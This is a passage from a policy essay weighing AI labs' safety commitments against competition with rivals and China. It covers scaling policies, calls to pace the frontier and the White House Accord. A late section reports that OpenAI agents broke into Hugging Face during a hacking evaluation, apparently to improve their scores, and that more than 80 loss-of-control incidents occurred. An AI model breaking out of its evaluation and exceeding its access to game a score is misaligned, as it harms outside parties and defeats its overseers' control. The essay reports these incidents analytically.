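- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

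The third condition depends on replacement. If a rival's model already lets anyone do something terrible, a second model that also allows it may add little to the overall risk. This holds under full replacement but usually not when the rival's model is weaker or harder to get. OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. A committee of its safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

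The fourth condition prevents a complete collapse in standards. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, no company that follows the clause will go below the least careful developer. But it could go almost that low, and the least careful developer would then largely set the standard for the others. Suppose two companies have safeguards that stop 90 percent of dangerous requests, and a third releases a comparable model that stops only 30 percent. Under identical clauses, both careful companies could go down to 40 percent and still comply, provided they judged that the overall risk had barely changed.

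Rivals could meet the trigger condition fairly easily. An open-weight model cannot have the kind of filter that a company runs on its own servers, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot's cuts.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in September 2023 with a stronger promise to stop training more capable models if the company's safety measures fell behind. The October 2024 version contained a condition much like OpenAI's, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without proper ones. The rationale was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small, which is the kind of reasoning Glover's bandits use.

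Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause even if its competitors did not. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and several of the strictest safeguards became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's reason was a clear example of the competitiveness objection. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In place of the dropped promise, it committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals.

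OpenAI kept its requirement but added an exception that applies only after a competitor has done something specific and OpenAI has announced that it is using the exception. Anthropic weakened its requirement before any particular competitor had given it a reason to. OpenAI's policy is therefore firmer about when the standard can fall, though OpenAI still makes the decision. Anthropic is more candid, because its policy doesn't include a promise that the company expected to break under pressure. Outsiders can still hold Anthropic to its reports and goals, but no longer to a pause.

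Both companies kept the commitments that took little time, such as reports and evaluations, and made the more time-consuming ones depend on what other developers did. Companies under commercial pressure would be likely to do this. It also suggests that a law would add most by requiring competitors to pause together, since developers will do much of the quicker work anyway but will pause only if their competitors have to.

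### September 2026

By the summer of 2026 many people inside the companies were asking for help with this problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, says that leading developers may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) counted signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

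The statement asks only for the ability to slow down later, so it is easier to sign than a call to slow down now. One signer, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing the growth of capabilities because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because he thought the July break-in at Hugging Face could have happened at any frontier company. He said he had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so extra time would now be useful.

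He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, the outside checkers with employee-like access that Anthropic promised to accept on its own. Banks already work with government supervisors in their offices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this would need government support because of antitrust law.
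3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, paying close attention to verification.

Anthropic did not offer to slow down on its own, which fits the pattern in its scaling policy.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rivals responded within hours to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the direction was correct and the details needed working through. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

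These executives gave up little by agreeing with an essay. Berkowitz noted that they had not settled what oversight or "slow" would mean, and that legislators were under growing pressure to act before the midterm elections. A company that expects regulation might prefer to help design it. However, Altman had told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. If safety was the main reason, OpenAI made a real sacrifice for it.

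Amodei also raised the competitiveness objection against his own plan. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security. Armstrong's model similarly limits the leader's caution by the size of its lead. The essay's three steps only partly solve this problem. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, but the lead is about three to eight months, so democratic coordination alone could not provide that time unless Chinese developers slowed too. The plan needs either an agreement with Beijing or a much longer lead, which is one reason he also wants tighter chip controls.

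Trump rejected the idea the next day, although he said "we can put guardrails". On 14 September he wrote that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident.

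### Permission to slow down

Sacks, who still chaired the president's council of advisers on science and technology, had already replied to the companies late on 12 September. He pointed out that the companies asking for a slower frontier were the ones building it, so they could "agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and to stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful products. He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example. Sacks wrote that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The conservative site Townhall summarised his point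 in the headline *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

Sacks was right that no law stops a company such as Anthropic from training its next model more slowly. His dare is a fair test of sincerity, because any company that believes its own warnings should be willing to give up something.

It is a poor test of whether a slowdown needs help from the government, though, because it leaves out the reason the companies gave. Each company might be willing to slow down if the others did but not alone, in which case all four would keep racing even though they wanted to stop. To escape that position by private agreement, the leaders need to know that the agreement is legal. Sacks told them to agree but, in the same message, opposed the waiver that would make agreeing legally safe.

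Within eight days, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (the former xAI) under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The allegations are unproven, and four executives praising an essay may not amount to an agreement. But the companies' lawyers would now probably advise against discussing release dates with a competitor.

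Product liability would not fill the gap. It pushes a company to avoid harms that victims can trace and the company can pay for, and Europe will extend strict liability to standalone software on 9 December, as Constantin notes. Liability gives a company much less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, since a bankrupt company pays only part of the damages. The worry in September was also largely about models that the companies had not yet sold.

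### The charge of capture

People with very different politics called the proposal self-serving. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration used that term for the companies' request for an exemption, and that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the liberal Washington Monthly, called the proposal a ruse and offered their own way of organising safety talks. In Beijing, analysts quoted by Global Times also described American companies' motives towards Chinese companies as self-serving.

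The critics mean different things by capture. Sacks fears an approval process that start-ups could not afford. The lawsuit is on behalf of customers, who may wait longer for better models. The Chinese analysts think a slowdown would preserve the United States' current lead. All three dangers are real, and which occurs depends on the details of the agreement.

An agreement among four rivals to slow down would probably raise their profits, or at least cut their spending on chips. That is a good reason to refuse the broad exemption that Law360 says they asked for, but a weaker reason to refuse a narrow one. Congress could allow the companies to discuss tests, safeguards and the conditions for pausing, but not prices, customers or chip purchases. It could also require a government official to attend, publish the results, and let the permission expire after two years. A company that wanted a cartel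 would have little use for such an exemption, so its willingness to accept one would be some evidence about its motives.

A law would make the exemption unnecessary for most purposes. If Congress requires the companies to test for three months, they don't have to agree among themselves to do it, and a start-up below the threshold is unaffected. Incumbents could still influence where the threshold falls, so the risk of capture remains, but the bargaining would be public.

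The capture charge is hard to reconcile with the claim that the companies are bluffing. If the companies never intend to slow down, an agreement would not restrict supply or raise prices. Critics can reasonably suspect that the companies want the legal protection without the restraint, but then they should ask for verification, which the first of Amodei's steps would provide.

### The White House Accord and Amodei's second essay

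On 29 September, sixteen days after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

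The Accord adopts part of Amodei's first step but omits the limit on speed in the second. Outside auditors who visit are closer to evaluators who work in the building than anything the six companies had previously accepted together, though they don't work there themselves. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The shared deadline also avoids the problem of going first, since a company that hires auditors at the same time as its five main competitors loses nothing to them.

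That makes the Accord a useful test of the competitiveness objection as it applies to rival companies. If competition held them back, they should meet these deadlines easily, since the burden is equal and small. If some of them miss the dates or hire friendly auditors, something else was holding them back. The Accord's weak point is enforcement, because a company that breaks a voluntary agreement risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which could fade with a new president or a new dispute. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

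Signing was easy for some companies, such as Nvidia, which sells chips to all the developers and loses little when its customers hire auditors. Chinese developers did not sign, so the national version of the objection still applies in principle, but audits and board meetings take so little time that they could hardly change the lead.

Amodei welcomed the Accord and called for further measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken voluntary first steps towards the other principles. He still considered a complete stop impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might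 then build powerful AI first.

The proposal would replace voluntary promises with law. A law that binds all American developers answers the objection that a company acting alone would fall behind its rivals, but it strengthens the objection about China, because a speed limit, unlike an audit, is meant to slow American developers down. The five elements therefore need separate judgements. Someone could accept the first three on the evidence about costs and reject the last two because of the size of the American lead over China.

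### Does visible safety win staff and customers?

If careful companies attracted the best people and the most customers, the objection that safety measures put a company behind its rivals would be wrong. Amodei has long argued something like this under the name "race to the top". In the November essay, he explains that he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

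The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety, as the 1,171 signatures suggest. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, made the same day, looks like an example. But OpenAI had other reasons to match, since it was recovering from the Hugging Face break-in and expecting regulation. The main evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting advantage.

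Whether the race to the top works probably depends on what the practice costs. Take a company with 1,000 researchers and a safety practice that uses 2 percent of their time, or 20 people's work. If the company makes 300 job offers a year and the practice raises the share of candidates who accept from 60 to 67 percent, it gains 21 researchers and the practice has paid for itself. Now suppose the company holds back a model that would earn $500 million a month. A two-month delay costs $1 billion, and no likely improvement in recruiting would repay that. (These figures are invented, but the gap between them is large enough to survive a lot of error.)

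Customers have even less reason to reward the most important safeguards. They will pay for a model that makes fewer false claims or doesn't delete their files, because they get the benefit. A company will have trouble selling a filter that stops a stranger from making a pathogen, because the filter protects people who aren't customers, and customers notice it only when it wrongly refuses a request.

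Company policies suggest that visible safety has not reliably won staff and customers. If it had, Anthropic would have had little reason to drop its promise to pause, and OpenAI would have gained by keeping its safeguards when a rival released a model without them. Amodei acknowledges that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead to do what it thought right. He offers this as proof of good faith, and it may be, but it also means that those choices did not bring a commercial return at the time.

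He also admits that, while a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, getting ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer could therefore justify almost any release as a way of keeping its influence over safety. That reasoning is hard to check from outside, and a company with no interest in safety would offer it too.

Anthropic could test part of Amodei's claim with records it already has. It publicly changed its scaling policy in February 2026. If candidates choose the company for its commitments, fewer of those with offers from several developers should have accepted Anthropic's in the following months, and more should have cited the policy as a reason for declining. OpenAI could run the same test on the months after the July break-in.

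## What a lead is worth against the risks of speed

Amodei thinks a company at the front of the field can do more to make its competitors careful than one at the back. His company, Anthropic, makes a similar argument about countries. It expects AI to become strong enough to alter the balance of power between nations, and thinks the leading country's political system will shape how everyone uses it. If so, losing the lead to China could be worse than the accident a safety rule might prevent, which is the stakes premise.

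### What the lead is supposed to protect

Anthropic's best example is its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese developer had built it first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it and could have gained further access to the computers that run American infrastructure. The Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a country ahead in AI would also pull ahead in those fields.

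Anthropic's other fear is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch, censor and arrest everyone else, which limits how much they can repress. AI could do much of that work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and monitor communications on a large scale.

Vance talks more about defence. He told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He has since called AI dominance critical for military defence in an interview described in Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. In September 2026 he rejected calls to slow down and described the companies' requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse", according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow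 AI development* (2026).

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 on the Department of War's AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Pentagon leaders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and ordered a board to meet monthly with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks".

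The risk of AI-aided repression depends mostly on how good China's models are, and much less on who is ahead. A police force that wants software to read private messages needs a model that reads well enough, and gains little if that model beats an American one. Chinese developers are about three to eight months behind, so the Chinese government will probably have most new AI capabilities within a year of their appearance in American models, whether or not American companies publish safety frameworks. Chip controls might delay that, but faster American progress would not, and it could speed things up if Chinese developers learn from American releases.

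The military argument does depend on relative strength, but Hegseth's memorandum is mainly about how quickly the armed forces adopt models that are already on sale. A testing law could slow adoption only by delaying a model's release, and Congress could let the Pentagon try the model while outside evaluators were still testing it.

Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk. He also asks officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which makes delay look more harmful than it usually is. Suppose a month without a new tool would lead to 1,000 deaths in wartime, and there is a 3 percent chance that a war will start this year. An average month this year then has about a 1.5 percent chance of falling in wartime, so the expected toll of a month's delay is about 15 deaths. The figure would be higher if soldiers need to practise with the tool before a war. But a weapon that does something its operators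 didn't intend is also a military failure, and an army can discover such failures with less harm in peacetime.

### The missing finish line

Arbel and Tokson object that an AI race has no end. The space race had an obvious one, when Americans put a flag on the Moon, but in AI each country keeps gaining abilities that the other soon copies. They think the only lasting way to win would be to disable the rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They argue that politicians who want this should say so in public.

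They also think the economic prize is small, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper or more convenient model. They cite a Google engineer's memo, "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Graylin takes the competition with China seriously, but in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* he too questions whether the first country to cross a finish line would gain a permanent advantage.

Arbel and Tokson's point that there is no finish line is a good answer to Trump, who wrote on 21 September that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). It is a weaker answer to Anthropic, which agrees with the point but wants a long lead and expects an ongoing contest in which being ahead still helps. A temporary advantage can have lasting effects if a country uses it at the right moment.

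Nuclear weapons are the usual example. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander notes that America's enemies soon had the bomb too, but America's brief dominance was enough to win the Second World War. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, and didn't stop Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948. An AI lead of three to eight months would give the leader much less time to use it.

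Alexander thinks most technologies were never races. Edison got rich from electricity, Ford from cars and Gates from computers, but none of them gave his country lasting dominance, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes, and Alexander expects most of AI to be like that.

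As AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* explains, believers in American dominance point to Britain's industrial revolution, which brought cultural influence as well as wealth. But Britain's lead lasted for decades, and depended more on using machines throughout its economy than on inventing them a few months early. The writer Sebastian Mallaby similarly suggests in *The AI Trilemma* that the AI contest may depend more on which country puts AI to work across its economy than on which builds the smartest model first. If he is right, a law requiring a handful of developers to test their models would hardly affect the outcome, but a broad law covering every hospital and employer that uses AI might.

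### If AI is ordinary, and if it isn't

Alexander accuses many people of inconsistency for saying both that nobody needs to worry about alignment because AI is just another technology, and that nobody has time for alignment because America has to win the race. Coming second is tolerable if AI is like electricity, but if AI is so powerful that coming second would be a catastrophe, an uncontrolled system would be one too. The stakes premise compares these two harms, and both tend to grow with AI's power.

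| If AI turns out to be | What a lead of some months is worth | The worst result of haste |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary general technology | Sales and a modest military advantage | Fraud, faulty products, local accidents |
| A powerful tool for hacking and weapons that improves steadily | Time to fix weaknesses before a rival can exploit them | Attackers get hold of a dangerous model |
| A system that soon exceeds people and improves itself | Possibly lasting dominance, if anyone controls it | Possibly the loss of human control everywhere |

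Alexander's comparison works least well in the middle case. He was writing before GPT-5, when a two-year gap meant having a somewhat worse chatbot. A model that can break into well-defended networks matters a great deal even if it isn't superhuman at everything, and a short lead in building one has a definite use. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in common software and engineers can fix 150 a month. With a seven-month lead, they can fix all of them before a rival has a similar model. With a four-month lead, they can fix 600, and the rival can attack through the other 400.

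Anyone who values the lead for this reason should also care about who gets the model first. Limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners at first was a safety measure that made the lead more useful, because it let defenders start fixing flaws before attackers had the same tool.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes an extreme case in which self-improving AI would shorten the timeline of innovation from months to seconds, possibly in code that nobody could read. A one-day lead might then be decisive, but the leader would not know what its system was doing. Alexander says that everyone he knows who expects such a sudden jump also expects disaster, because developers couldn't correct a system's faults at one level before it had moved far beyond it. Arbel and Tokson call building superintelligence before anyone can align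 it "a race toward a brick wall".

If the jump takes a year or two, Amodei has a better answer. The leader can use part of its lead to make the system safe, and Anthropic hopes that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to do this. I think this is the strongest argument for a lead, but it undercuts the objection people usually base on it. A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, so someone who opposes every measure that would shorten the lead rules out its best use.

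### Harms that come back to the leader

A country that skips precautions to stay ahead bears some of the risk itself. If an American model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, Americans can catch the disease. If Chinese spies steal the weights of the best American model, the United States loses much of its lead, and the better the model is, the more China gains. If a developer publishes a model that can help make weapons, every hostile government can download it. Abiri concludes that racing without rules arms the adversaries the race was supposed to hold back.

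Milder versions of this have already happened. According to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*, Anthropic said on 10 September 2026 that foreign actors, some in China, Russia and Iran, had used its Claude models for hacking, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. Google has reported that groups linked to those countries and North Korea tried to use its Gemini models for hacking and espionage. A more capable American model with the same safeguards would probably help such people more.

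These shared harms mean that the break-even condition, under which the objection succeeds if qB > rA, needs a correction. B is the harm of losing the lead, but holding the lead also causes harm. The leader's models are the ones most worth stealing, and the leader meets new dangers before anyone else has learned to handle them. A rival that expects to be helpless soon might also attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, a possibility that worries Arbel and Tokson. Let L be the harm that a country suffers from being first and would avoid by being second. Losing the lead then costs B − L, and the objection succeeds only if

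q(B − L) > rA.

In the earlier example with A at 100 and B at 800, the measure prevented harm worth 1 and caused harm worth 1.6, so the objection succeeded. If L is 400, the measure causes harm worth only 0.8, and the objection fails.

An objector can reasonably reply that if China led, its models would be the most dangerous, and a Chinese accident could cross borders as easily as an American one. The risk might even grow, because Chinese developers may be less careful. Anthropic cites a test by the US government's CAISI in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. So L may be large for theft, since a country in second place has less to steal, but close to zero or negative for accidents.

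The same fact gives the two countries a reason to work together. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing its own development. American experts could, for example, explain to Chinese developers how to test whether a model helps with pathogens, which would reduce a danger to Americans without making any Chinese model more capable.

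### What the Hugging Face break-in cost OpenAI

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a hacking evaluation, apparently to get a better score. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no other effect on its customers' models or applications. Hugging Face is also an American company, and being in a country that is competing with China did not protect it.

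The failure first delayed OpenAI's own work. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company then came under investigation. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa Republican Brenna Bird, told the company to preserve everything relating to it. Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, opened his own investigation in September, two months before he sued.

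Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, though it had told the public about only 27. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to make each of the two OpenAI organisations he is suing pay $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but could reach $5 billion if it counted a million misleading statements to users.

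OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Several other labs did disclose their own escapes that summer.

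The break-in took up OpenAI's time, created legal work and damaged trust in the company, but OpenAI stayed in the leading group and had GPT-6 Astra on the market by October. If the pause in training delayed it by a week, that is several times the day or two a year by which rules adding 2 percent to the cost of training would shorten the American lead. But to save as much time as they take, the rules would have to lower the yearly chance of such an incident by 14 to 29 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a disclosure law. A pause at one company also slows the country less than a rule that binds every company.

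### What a real disaster might do to the rules

An accident that killed people could harm competitiveness far more. Nuclear power is a worrying precedent. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, although none had failed. The public is already wary of AI. Polling cited in the September analysis found that about eight in ten Americans, including majorities of both parties, support more regulation.

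If an American model caused mass casualties, Congress might require a licence for every large training run. American developers could then lose more time in one year than they would lose to testing laws in ten, while Chinese developers carried on much as before. Someone whose main concern is China therefore has a reason to want light rules now, provided those rules make such an accident less likely.

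The argument has limits. The July break-in didn't lead to a federal safety law, and Trump and Vance both rejected a slowdown two months later. Making the argument also means predicting disaster, a habit Hirschman warned reformers about. If the disaster did happen, the heavier rules might be the right ones, so counting them only as a loss would be odd.

### Judgements that no cost figure settles

Two people could agree on every probability in this argument and still disagree about what to do, because one might fear Chinese dominance far more than the other does. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* says the answer to its title question depends on whether you think the United States and China are in an existential struggle. That judgment depends partly on evidence about Beijing's intentions and partly on how much a person values living under an elected government.

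Alexander takes the unusual position that in a world with almost unlimited wealth, it would matter much less whether Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg was in charge. He argues that Xi put Uighurs in camps because he feared revolt, and that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no need for camps. As long as the ruler isn't a sadist, Alexander doesn't think that choosing who rules is worth a lower chance that humanity survives.

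Many people would reject this for several reasons. Governments have also persecuted people over religion and ideology, and greater wealth may not stop that. Dictatorships have often ended when soldiers or police refused to obey, but automated enforcers might never refuse, so a dictatorship that relied on them could be as permanent as extinction. Someone who accepts this might run a higher risk of disaster to avoid such a dictatorship, and no estimate of compliance costs would prove them wrong.

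People also disagree about whose harm counts. An American official may care mostly about Americans, but a pathogen made with an American model could kill people in Kenya or Brazil, who gain little from the American lead and have no vote on how fast American companies should go. Some people also think a government bears more blame for a disaster that its own companies cause than for one it fails to prevent abroad. On that view, A should count for more than B even when the same number of people would die.
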